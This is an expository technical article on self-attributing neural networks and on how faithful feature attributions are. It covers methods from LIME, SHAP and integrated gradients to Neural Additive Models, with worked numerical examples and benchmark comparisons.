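# Self-attributing neural networks and the faithfulness of their explanations

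## Feature attribution and networks that explain themselves

A self-attributing neural network (SANN) computes its output as a weighted sum of terms, each belonging to a known part of the input. Because this sum produces the output, it can also serve as an explanation. A user can look up the terms for a region of an image or a column of a table to see what that part added to the output.

Most neural networks have no such structure. A network may correctly label a chest X-ray "fracture", but its users cannot tell whether the label came from a bone fragment or from an unrelated line elsewhere in the image. Physicians, lenders and scientists who rely on such models often need to know what a prediction was based on. Post-hoc attribution computes importance scores for a network after it has been trained. SANNs instead have a restricted design, chosen before training, that makes the scores part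 of the prediction. The main concern with both approaches is faithfulness, which is roughly whether an explanation reflects the information that the model actually used.

### A linear model in numbers

A feature is a unit of the input to which a person might want to assign importance, such as a column in a table, a pixel or patch of pixels in an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An attribution gives each feature a number. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines the most common form, local feature attribution, as a vector of $d$ scores that explains a single prediction, where $d$ is the number of features.

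The simplest case is a linear model. Suppose that a lender uses one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. The model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the intercept. For one applicant the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
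| Missed payments | 2 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Years at current address | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Intercept | | | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.5** |

The total is a logit, a score that can be any real number. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns a logit $z$ into a probability, here 0.62. (A network that chooses among many classes computes one logit for each class.) The last column of the table is an exact attribution because it lists everything that went into the logit and nothing else.

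A mask defines precisely what it means to remove a feature. It is a vector with a one for each feature to keep and a zero for each feature to remove. The mask (1, 0, 1) keeps income and years at the address and sets missed payments to zero. This raises the applicant's logit from 0.5 to 2.0, exactly the change of 1.5 expected from the table. *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) points out that weight times value in a linear model gives the exact effect of adding or removing any set of features.

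The account is exact only for the logit. Removing the two missed payments raises this applicant's probability from 0.62 to 0.88, but an applicant with the same two missed payments and a logit of 3.0 would gain less than 4 percentage points from the same change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off in which scores on the logit scale keep their linear meaning but are further from the model's final decision than probabilities are.

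The explanation also depends on which value represents a feature's absence. Zero missed payments means a clean record, which is different from having no information. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) measure each feature of a linear model from its average instead of from zero, so its score is the weight times the difference between its value and the average. If the average applicant has missed one payment, the score for missed payments is −0.75 instead of −1.5, and the constant changes to make up the difference. Both versions add up to 0.5, but the first compares the applicant with one whose features are all zero, and the second with the average applicant.

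### Why a deep network offers no such account

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. Its inputs are observations or measurements, each weight gives the size and direction of one feature's effect, and the model adds these effects, so each one stays separate.

A deep network loses the last two. Each of its many layers computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a non-linear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Brendel and Bethge (2019) explain in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that, after a few layers, the effect of any part of the input on a hidden unit depends on the state of many other parts. Text models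 have the same problem in a less obvious form. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the internal vector for one word may carry information from every other word in the passage. A heatmap that colours words by the importance of their vectors can therefore mislead.

Even a simple non-linear function shows the difficulty. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 1. Setting either feature alone to zero lowers the output by 1. The two effects sum to 2, twice the output, and no fixed weight on either feature describes them.

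### How post-hoc methods produce scores

Lundberg and Lee argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that people need a simpler model to explain a complex one. Several popular methods build such a model.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which pieces were left intact, using only a small number of pieces and giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is highly non-linear even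 near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the output that one would expect from the model given only the features in the set $S$, and $F$ for the set of all features. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

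The score for feature $i$ is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The scores plus the starting value $v(\varnothing)$ add up to the model's output. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so software estimates the average from a sample, for instance with a weighted regression similar to LIME's.

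Gradient methods use the network's derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the saliency map for image classifiers, which scores each pixel by how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in it and needs only one backward pass. These maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common remedy, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. It averages the gradients over each channel to get that channel's weight, sums the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. The resulting heatmap is coarser but follows the class more closely.

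A gradient describes only small changes, however, and this can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output goes from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and $x$ gets no credit at all. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input and multiplies by the distance covered:

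$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, these scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Post-hoc scores can add up too, but many different sets of scores do so for the same output. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. The function can't be used to decide between them, because it doesn't use either set of scores to compute its output.

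### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a model that does use its scores. They started from the linear model and relaxed it in steps, trying to keep it readable at each one. To begin with, they let the weights depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta(x)_i\, x_i,$$

where a deep network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$. This looks like a linear model, but on its own it explains nothing. Take any network $F$ and any input whose first feature is not zero, set $\theta(x)_1 = F(x)/x_1$ and set all the other coefficients to zero. The sum equals $F(x)$ exactly, and the "explanation" credits everything to the first feature no matter what $F$ does.

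Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the coefficients to change slowly, so that the model behaves like an ordinary linear model in the neighbourhood of each input. They also replace the raw features with more meaningful quantities $h(x)_i$, which they call interpretable atoms, because a single pixel means little to a person. The result is the self-explaining neural network:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta(x)_i\, h(x)_i.$$

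The full definition allows some alternatives to addition, as long as increasing a term never lowers the output, and requires $k$ to be small enough for a person to understand.

Training encourages stability through a penalty, $\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \rVert$, where $J_h$ holds the derivatives of the atoms with respect to the input. The two expressions inside the penalty would be identical if the coefficients were constant, so the gap between them measures how much the coefficients vary with the input. The trick with $F(x)/x_1$ would generally incur a large penalty. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. However, the penalty does not guarantee that the coefficients are stable for every input.

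The atoms can be raw features, aggregates of chosen features, filters designed by experts, distances to stored examples, or concepts that the network learns. In the digit experiments, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens. A second network computes the values of these concepts from the whole image. The sum shows a user that "diagonal stroke" contributed a lot to the output, but not which pixels were responsible.

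### The narrower class

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, close this gap by tying each atom to specific features. They define a self-attributing neural network as a function that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a number of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i\, h(x_{G_i}).$$

Here $m$ is the number of terms, which need not equal $d$. Each group $G_i$ is a subset of the feature positions $\{1, \dots, d\}$, and groups may overlap. The network computes the atom $h(x_{G_i})$ only from $x_{G_i}$, the part of the input at those positions. The paper describes atoms as embeddings, but each must be a single number for the sum to produce one. The coefficient on the atom is $\theta(x)_i$, and their product is the contribution of the $i$-th group.

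Suppose a SANN classifies the five-word review "The plot is not good", where a positive logit means a positive review. It might use the groups {not, good}, with an atom of −3.0 and a coefficient of 0.8, and {plot}, with an atom of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.2. Multiplying each atom by its coefficient gives contributions of −2.4 and 0.1, which add up to a logit of −2.3, or a probability of about 9% that the review is positive. If we replace "plot" with "ending" and keep the grouping the same, the atom for "not good" stays at −3.0 because it depends only on those two words. Its coefficient may well change, since $\theta$ takes the whole review as input.

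The definition has no counterpart to the stability condition of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Read literally, it even allows the $F(x)/x_1$ trick, with $x_1$ as the only atom. How much a particular SANN explains therefore depends a good deal on how it sets its coefficients and picks its groups.

The name is recent and the designs are mostly older. The 2023 version of the same work spoke of "grouped attributions"; the 2025 version, which the authors presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduced the term SANN and sorted existing models under it. The main ones fit the formula as follows:

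- Neural Additive Models, from Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, use one feature per group, a separate small network for each atom, and a fixed coefficient of 1.
- BagNet, from Brendel and Bethge, uses one small square patch of the image per group and averages the atoms, so that every coefficient is $1/m$.
- FRESH, from Jain and colleagues, has a single group, a selected part of the text, and its one atom is the entire output of a classifier that receives only that part.
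- Sum-of-Parts, from You and colleagues, learns to produce several masks for each input, runs an existing trained network on each masked copy to get the atoms, and learns the coefficients as well.

Many other networks have built-in explanations but are not SANNs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts self-interpretable networks into attribution-based, function-based, concept-based, prototype-based and rule-based designs. A concept-based network might compute "striped wings" and "long beak" from a whole photograph of a bird and base its prediction on those. A prototype-based network compares the input with stored examples, so its atoms are measures of similarity. Such atoms may be easier to understand than a patch of pixels, but they are not parts of the input, so You and colleagues consider these networks not directly comparable with SANNs. Brendel and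 Bethge see a further difficulty with prototypes, because two images can be close together in a network's internal representation without sharing any feature that a person would recognise.

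## What it means for a decomposition to be faithful

You et al. call the weighted sum of a SANN "faithful-by-construction" and cite Lyu et al. (2024) in support. Whether the phrase is justified depends on what "faithful" means. By the usual definition, given in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

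Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A heatmap might highlight random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People may make better decisions with these heatmaps, because they trust the model more when the highlighted words look sensible, even though the heatmaps are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and can't establish its faithfulness.

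The definition is good enough to make this distinction but too loose to prove anything about. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two networks that both output $x_1 + 3x_2$ for every input. The first uses the fixed weights 1 and 3. The second uses the $F(x)/x_1$ trick, with a weight of $(x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$ on $x_1$ and a weight of 0 on $x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, both networks output 14, but the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 12 in the first network and 14 and 0 in the second.

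Whether "14 and 0" is a faithful explanation of the network that produced it depends on what "reasoning process" means. The network did multiply $x_1$ by 7 and $x_2$ by 0, but it used $x_2$ to compute the 7, so the explanation leaves out most of what determined the output. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, reading off the weights is an unfaithful method, because it gives different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. On a more literal reading of "reasoning process", both explanations are correct.

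Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. They also warn that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", and want built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their example is attention, the weights a text model uses to combine information from different words. Researchers once considered these weights inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on that.

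### Four properties that can be checked

Several narrower properties are precise enough to prove or test. In the table, $\alpha_i = \theta(x)_i\,h(x_{G_i})$ is the contribution of group $i$.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Summation | The contributions, plus a stated constant if there is one, equal the output $f(x)$. |
| Locality | If two inputs have the same values at the positions in $G_i$, they have the same atom for that group. |
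| Sufficiency | If we keep the features in a set $S$ and fill in the rest by a stated rule, the prediction stays the same. |
| Agreement | For every change to the input in a stated family, the actual change in the output differs from the change that the contributions imply by at most a tolerance $\xi$. |

The summation property applies to one input at a time and takes only arithmetic to check. Locality, which usually follows from the architecture, restricts only the atoms, not the coefficients or the choice of groups.

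Sufficiency depends on the rule for filling in missing features. The loan applicant in the earlier example had a logit of 0.5, and we can suppose the lender predicts repayment whenever the logit is positive. If we keep the applicant's income and set the other two features to zero, the logit is 1.0 and the prediction is still repayment, so income is sufficient under this rule. A stricter rule would require the prediction to stay the same for any values of the other features. Income is not sufficient under that rule, because three missed payments and no years at the current address would give a logit of −1.25. The complete input is sufficient under any rule, so sufficiency is informative only when $S$ is small. Some methods train a network to satisfy sufficiency or certify that it holds.

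People tend to assume agreement when they read an attribution. If a group contributes −2.4, they expect the output to rise by 2.4 when that group is removed. The earlier review, "The plot is not good", shows how this can fail. Its groups {not, good} and {plot} contributed −2.4 and 0.1, which implies that the logit would be 0.1 without "not good". But if the network always rescales its coefficients to add up to 1, removing "not good" raises the coefficient of {plot} from 0.2 to 1, and the logit equals the atom of {plot}, 0.5. The predicted logit is therefore off by 0.4, even though summation and locality both hold.

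For some SANNs, the structure guarantees agreement. The groups and coefficients must be fixed, and every atom must be zero when its features are absent. Deleting a set of features then changes the output by exactly the sum of the contributions removed, as long as the set contains all or none of each group's features. If we delete only "not" from the group {not, good}, we can't infer the change in output from the contributions, because the change depends on how the network computes that group's atom.

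### Valid interventions and Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn agreement into a general definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
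- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

Validity matters because a network trained without blanked-out words has to extrapolate when it gets one. Its output may then change more because of the unfamiliar blank than because of the missing word.

Madsen and colleagues reserve the term "inherently interpretable" for models that meet three more conditions. The scored quantities must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and the quantities together must account for a minimum share of the prediction. A variable labelled "sports", for example, might also encode information about gender. Its score could perfectly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the label would be incomplete.

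To put this into practice, they trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its training hides random tokens behind a special mask token, and the model learns to fill them in. Masking a token is therefore a valid intervention for this model. A concept module sits just before the output layer and splits the hidden state $h$, the vector that the network has computed for a token, into three parts:

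$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for labelled concepts, from a library of over 33,000, and $\hat u$ is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Because the output layer is linear, every logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the individual concepts and the residual.

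This exactness is guaranteed, however, because the residual is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$. The three parts add up to $h$ even if the concept terms are nonsense. Madsen and colleagues call a decomposition with a dominant residual "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage this, they randomly drop the residual during training and train the unlabelled part to reconstruct what the labelled part misses. They also measure the share of each logit's magnitude that comes from concepts. That share includes the unlabelled concepts, so even a high value doesn't mean that a person could interpret the prediction.

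Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across three orders of magnitude of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Four measures of interpretability improved with scale: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how little the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap, the share of the logit that comes from concepts, and how well each concept's vector matches related words. None of these measures compares the predicted effect of masking an input token with the actual effect.

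Steerling-8B computes attributions to input tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token, since a token is either masked or not, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one of states that the model was trained on. For the concept scores, the hidden state can carry information from anywhere in the available context, so a concept's contribution can't be traced to particular words, and Steerling-8B is therefore not a SANN.

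### Exact sums that explain nothing

A residual is one way to make a sum exact without explaining anything, and the $F(x)/x_1$ trick is another. An even simpler version of the trick works for any black-box function $F$ and any input. Set every atom to 1, set $\theta(x)_1 = F(x)$ and set all the other coefficients to zero:

$$f(x) = F(x)\cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 1 + \dots + 0 \cdot 1 = F(x).$$

The locality property also holds, because a constant doesn't depend on any feature outside its group. Yet all the credit goes to whichever group we numbered 1. If that is the top-left corner of an image, the corner "explains" every prediction, and renumbering the groups moves all the credit elsewhere. The problem shows up only in agreement, because blanking out the corner should remove the whole output, but for most images the output would hardly change.

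Nobody would build this network on purpose, but training can produce something close to it. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) introduced a design in which a deep network reads a row of a table and outputs the weights of a linear model for that row:

$$f(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j.$$

The original work claimed that the network learns by itself to give similar weights to neighbouring rows. Hammer and colleagues object that training constrains only the total, so the network can reach the right answer with very misleading weights, such as the 7 and 0 in their example.

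They add that the original design worsens the problem with its L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss to encourage sparse explanations. For a given output, this penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest value. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, the true weights of 1 and 3 give an output of 14 and a penalty of 4, while weights of 0 and 3.5 give the same output with a penalty of only 3.5. The intercept $w_0$ counts as a feature whose value is always 1, so when every other feature is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the intercept.

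The same thing happened in their experiment. They generated data from $y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with a little noise and trained networks on 2,000 rows. The table gives the weights for one arbitrarily chosen test row, with $x_1 = -0.095$ and $x_2 = -0.333$. The true values come from the function's derivatives at that point, and the last column uses a penalty that Hammer and colleagues propose.

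| | True value | Original design | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight on $x_1$ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight on $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The correct output for this row is about 0.60, and the original design put nearly all of it into the intercept. A user would conclude that neither feature had any effect, although the predictions were nearly as accurate as the noise allows. This collapse can happen but does not always. With a different deep network in the same design, the two weights were 0.49 and 0.70, which are too low but not absurd.

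The new penalty, local fidelity regularization, makes agreement part of the training. For each row $x$, the method picks similar rows and creates $K$ artificial points $\tilde x_k$ on the lines between them and $x$. The linear model for $x$ must then predict what the full network outputs at those points:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(f(\tilde x_k) - w_0(x) - \sum_j w_j(x)\,\tilde x_{kj}\Bigr)^2.$$

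This has the same aim as the stability penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but it compares outputs at points some distance apart instead of using derivatives, which can be noisy and take a lot of computation to include in training. The artificial points also lie between real rows, so they are less likely to be unrealistic than a row with a feature set to zero.

Hammer and colleagues also tested the penalty on synthetic data with known feature importances. Their main measure was the squared error in using the weights to predict the effect of small changes to the input, scaled by the size of the changes. On step-like functions, the penalty reduced this error from 3.95 to 0.13, compared with 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. A large gain was expected because training targets almost the same quantity. The methods mostly performed alike on measures based only on the ranking of the features.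 The penalty did not make predictions worse overall. The average AUROC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) across seven real datasets rose from 0.808 to 0.818, though AUROC fell on two of them.

Hammer and colleagues overstate what their penalty does when they say it guarantees faithful explanations, because a penalty discourages errors during training but doesn't limit them on new inputs. Even exact local weights can mispredict the effect of larger changes. For $y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, the output is 9, both local weights are 3 and the intercept is −3. Each feature contributes 6, which is how much the output falls if we set that feature alone to 0. If we set both to 0, the contributions imply an output of −3, but the function returns 1.

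### Aligned explanations

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, ask for something more structural. They call an explanation aligned if the model computes a set of scores and then obtains its prediction by combining those scores with interpretable features in a simple way. Their own design for images, the pointwise-interpretable network or PiNet, computes

$$\hat y = a + b\sum_i \pi(x)_i\,z_i,$$

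where $z_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $\pi(x)_i$ is its coefficient. An encoder condenses the image into internal features, and a decoder expands them into a map with one coefficient per pixel. In a "soft" variant, Lobet and Chiaromonte replace every $z_i$ with 1, so that the output depends only on the sum of the coefficients. These are exactly the atoms of the trivial decomposition.

Whether such a network explains anything therefore depends on its decoder. Lobet and Chiaromonte generated images with up to four shapes and trained PiNets to detect whether any was a triangle. One version, with a simple decoder that ignored the image's spatial layout, classified accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles barely better than chance. Their explanation is that the encoder had already computed the answer and the decoder only converted it into coefficients. Decoders built from transposed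 convolutions, which enlarge a coarse map step by step and keep neighbouring regions together, did far better. Their raw maps also beat Grad-CAM. However, when each method was given its best cut-off for separating important from unimportant pixels, PiNets needed extra techniques, such as averaging ten networks, to match Grad-CAM.

The failed version's explanations were still aligned, since its coefficients did produce the output. Lobet and Chiaromonte accept this and add three criteria. An explanation should be meaningful (it highlights the relevant parts of the image), robust (it doesn't depend on the surrounding context) and sufficient. To test sufficiency, they multiply the image by its coefficients, run the network on the result and measure how much accuracy drops. Penalizing the difference between the original coefficients and those from the second run during training made the drop much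 smaller.

Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept the criterion of meaningfulness. They reject tests based on human-provided labels because these show what a model should use rather than what it does use. Their objection is weaker for the triangle images, where only the shapes determine the label.

Another experiment suggests that even the soft variant can work. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet on satellite images using only the number of flooded pixels in each image as the target. Its coefficient maps overlapped with the hand-drawn flood maps by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for a network with the same encoder and decoder trained on the flood maps themselves. The PiNet did better than the failed triangle detector because its decoder respects the layout of the image, and probably also because its target rewards precise counting. The exact sum does not explain the difference,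 since both models had one.

### Networks of the form W(x)x

In some networks the weights are neither fixed nor free for a separate network to choose. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the weighted sum in each unit of a network with

$$|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $\cos(x, \hat w)$ measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger $B$, the unit responds strongly only when the input and the weights are well aligned. For any given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts as a linear function with rescaled weights. Multiplying the rescaled weights of all the layers gives a single matrix $W(x)$, and the output of the whole network is $W(x)\,x$. Each feature's contribution is its value times the matching entry of $W(x)$.

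The contributions sum to the full output only if the network has no bias terms, which are constants that ordinary layers add. *B-cosification* (2024) therefore removes bias terms when converting existing image networks to B-cos networks, and *B-cos LM* (2025) does the same for language models.

XDNN, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the same form but keeps the usual ReLU units and removes only the biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and for functions of this kind the gradient times the input equals the output, so $W(x)$ is the gradient. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends B-cos to networks that process graphs, argues that training pushes the weights of a B-cos network to line up with the input patterns that matter for the task, whereas the weights of a ReLU network generally have no such interpretation.

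Both designs fit the definition of a SANN if we treat each feature as its own group, with the feature's value as the atom and its entry of $W(x)$ as the coefficient. Summation and locality hold, but agreement can fail badly. A single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, with contributions of 1.8 and 0. Setting the second feature to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so that feature was lowering the output by 1.2 despite its contribution of zero. ReLU networks without biases have the same problem. One that computes the earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ gives $x_2$ a contribution of zero at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, even though removing $x_2$ would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

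Researchers don't agree on how to classify these networks. You and colleagues list XDNN among the SANNs but group B-cos with the post-hoc methods, although the two have the same form. Lobet and Chiaromonte exclude B-cos from their aligned models because the network multiplies the input by weights in its first layer, and the linear form appears only when one collapses all the later layers into $W(x)$. B-cos and XDNN have an advantage over the trivial decomposition because the layers that compute the output also determine $W(x)$, so nobody can reassign credit arbitrarily. But their contributions describe the calculation at one input and, without further tests, reveal little about what would happen if a feature were missing.

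### Inside the atom and beyond the logit

Even a decomposition with all four properties can be uninformative. Put every feature into a single group, set its coefficient to 1 and let its atom be the black box $F(x)$ itself. The sum is exact, the atom depends only on its group, the group is sufficient, and if we measure contributions from the output for an empty input, removing the group has exactly the stated effect. The explanation is that the prediction depends on the input. Real SANNs lie between this extreme and one feature per group. A larger group lets an atom capture more complicated patterns, but the sum gives no information about how the features inside the group combine. With FRESH, for example, a user learns which words the text classifier received and nothing about what it did with them. (The choice of words may also give away the answer, a problem known as leakage.)

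The other limit is that, as in the loan example, the contributions add up to logits and not to probabilities. With several classes, each class's probability also depends on the logits of all the others. Suppose that, without a certain image patch, the logits for "cat" and "dog" are both 1, so each has a probability of 50%. If the patch contributes 2 to "cat" and 3 to "dog", the probability of "cat" falls to 27%, even though the patch's contribution to "cat" is positive.

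An explanation of why the network chose one class over another should therefore subtract one class's contributions from the other's. Here the patch's contribution to "cat" minus its contribution to "dog" is −1, which has the right sign. These differences also sum exactly to the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities.

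## One feature per term: Neural Additive Models

In a Neural Additive Model (NAM), each term has a single feature and a coefficient of 1, so a feature's contribution depends only on that feature's value. This is the strongest form of locality because it covers the whole contribution, not only the atom. A user can plot every possible contribution before seeing any case, and the plots describe the model on every input.

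NAMs are a neural version of the generalized additive model (GAM), which statisticians have used since the 1980s. For an input with $K$ features, we can write a GAM as

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_k).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected value of the quantity to be predicted, $\beta$ is the intercept, and each shape function $f_k$ takes a single feature. The link function $g$ converts the prediction to the scale on which the terms add up. For a yes-or-no question, $g$ is usually $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the terms add up to a logit. For a quantity such as a house price, $g$ usually leaves the prediction unchanged. A linear model is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

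Early GAMs used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, and later ones used boosted decision trees. Agarwal and colleagues instead use a small neural network for each shape function and train all the networks together.

### A prediction in numbers

Suppose that a NAM replaces the lender's linear model from the earlier example. For the same applicant, the calculation might look like this:

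| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 0.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −1.1 |
| Years at current address | 5 | 0.2 |
| Intercept | | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | **0.5** |

The logit is again 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Unlike a straight line, though, the network for missed payments can level off. It might output 0.4 for none, −0.3 for one, −1.1 for two and −1.2 for three, so that the third missed payment hardly matters.

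If the applicant had no missed payments instead of two, their logit would rise by 0.4 − (−1.1) = 1.5. The same change would raise any other applicant's logit by the same amount, whatever their income. If several features change at once, the logit changes by exactly the sum of the changes in their terms. NAMs therefore satisfy agreement with a tolerance of zero for every change to the input.

Agarwal and colleagues shift each shape function so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjust the intercept to compensate. A contribution of −1.1 then means 1.1 below the average score for that feature, and deleting a term has the same effect as giving everyone the average score. (The contributions also equal the model's Shapley values, if we average missing features over the training data.)

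### Fitting jagged curves

Real shape functions can have sharp jumps, for instance where doctors begin a treatment once a measurement passes a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth out such jumps. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units on 100 evenly spaced inputs, each with its own random probability of a positive label. After 10,000 passes through the data, the network had learned only a fairly smooth curve.

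Their remedy is the exp-centered (ExU) unit, which computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}_n\bigl(e^{w}(x-b)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}_n$ is a ReLU that stops rising at $n$. The exponential allows a moderate weight $w$ to produce a steep slope. With $w = 3$, $b = 0.5$ and $n = 1$, the slope is about 20, and the output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0.50 to 0.55. A network of these units fitted the random data far better. That test measures the ability to memorise, however, and a network that memorises easily also overfits easily.

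Four kinds of regularisation counteract this. Dropout disables random hidden units during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. A penalty on the squared output of each shape function keeps that term near zero unless the data support a larger value. Feature dropout removes entire feature networks at random, which tends to spread contributions across correlated features.

The ExU units mattered less than their prominence in the paper suggests. The hyperparameter search selected them for two of five datasets. They raised the score on the credit card fraud dataset from about 0.974 to 0.980 and made almost no difference on the other.

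To show the uncertainty in the curves, Agarwal and colleagues train many NAMs and draw each one's shape function as a thin line over bars that show the amount of data. The lines usually diverge where data are scarce.

### The original comparisons

The models predict deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II) and fraudulent card transactions on the first two datasets in the table, and California house prices and FICO credit scores on the other two. Higher AUC and lower root mean squared error (RMSE) are better. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM built from boosted trees, while XGBoost is a boosted-tree model without the additive restriction.

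| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Fraud (AUC) | Housing (RMSE) | FICO (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
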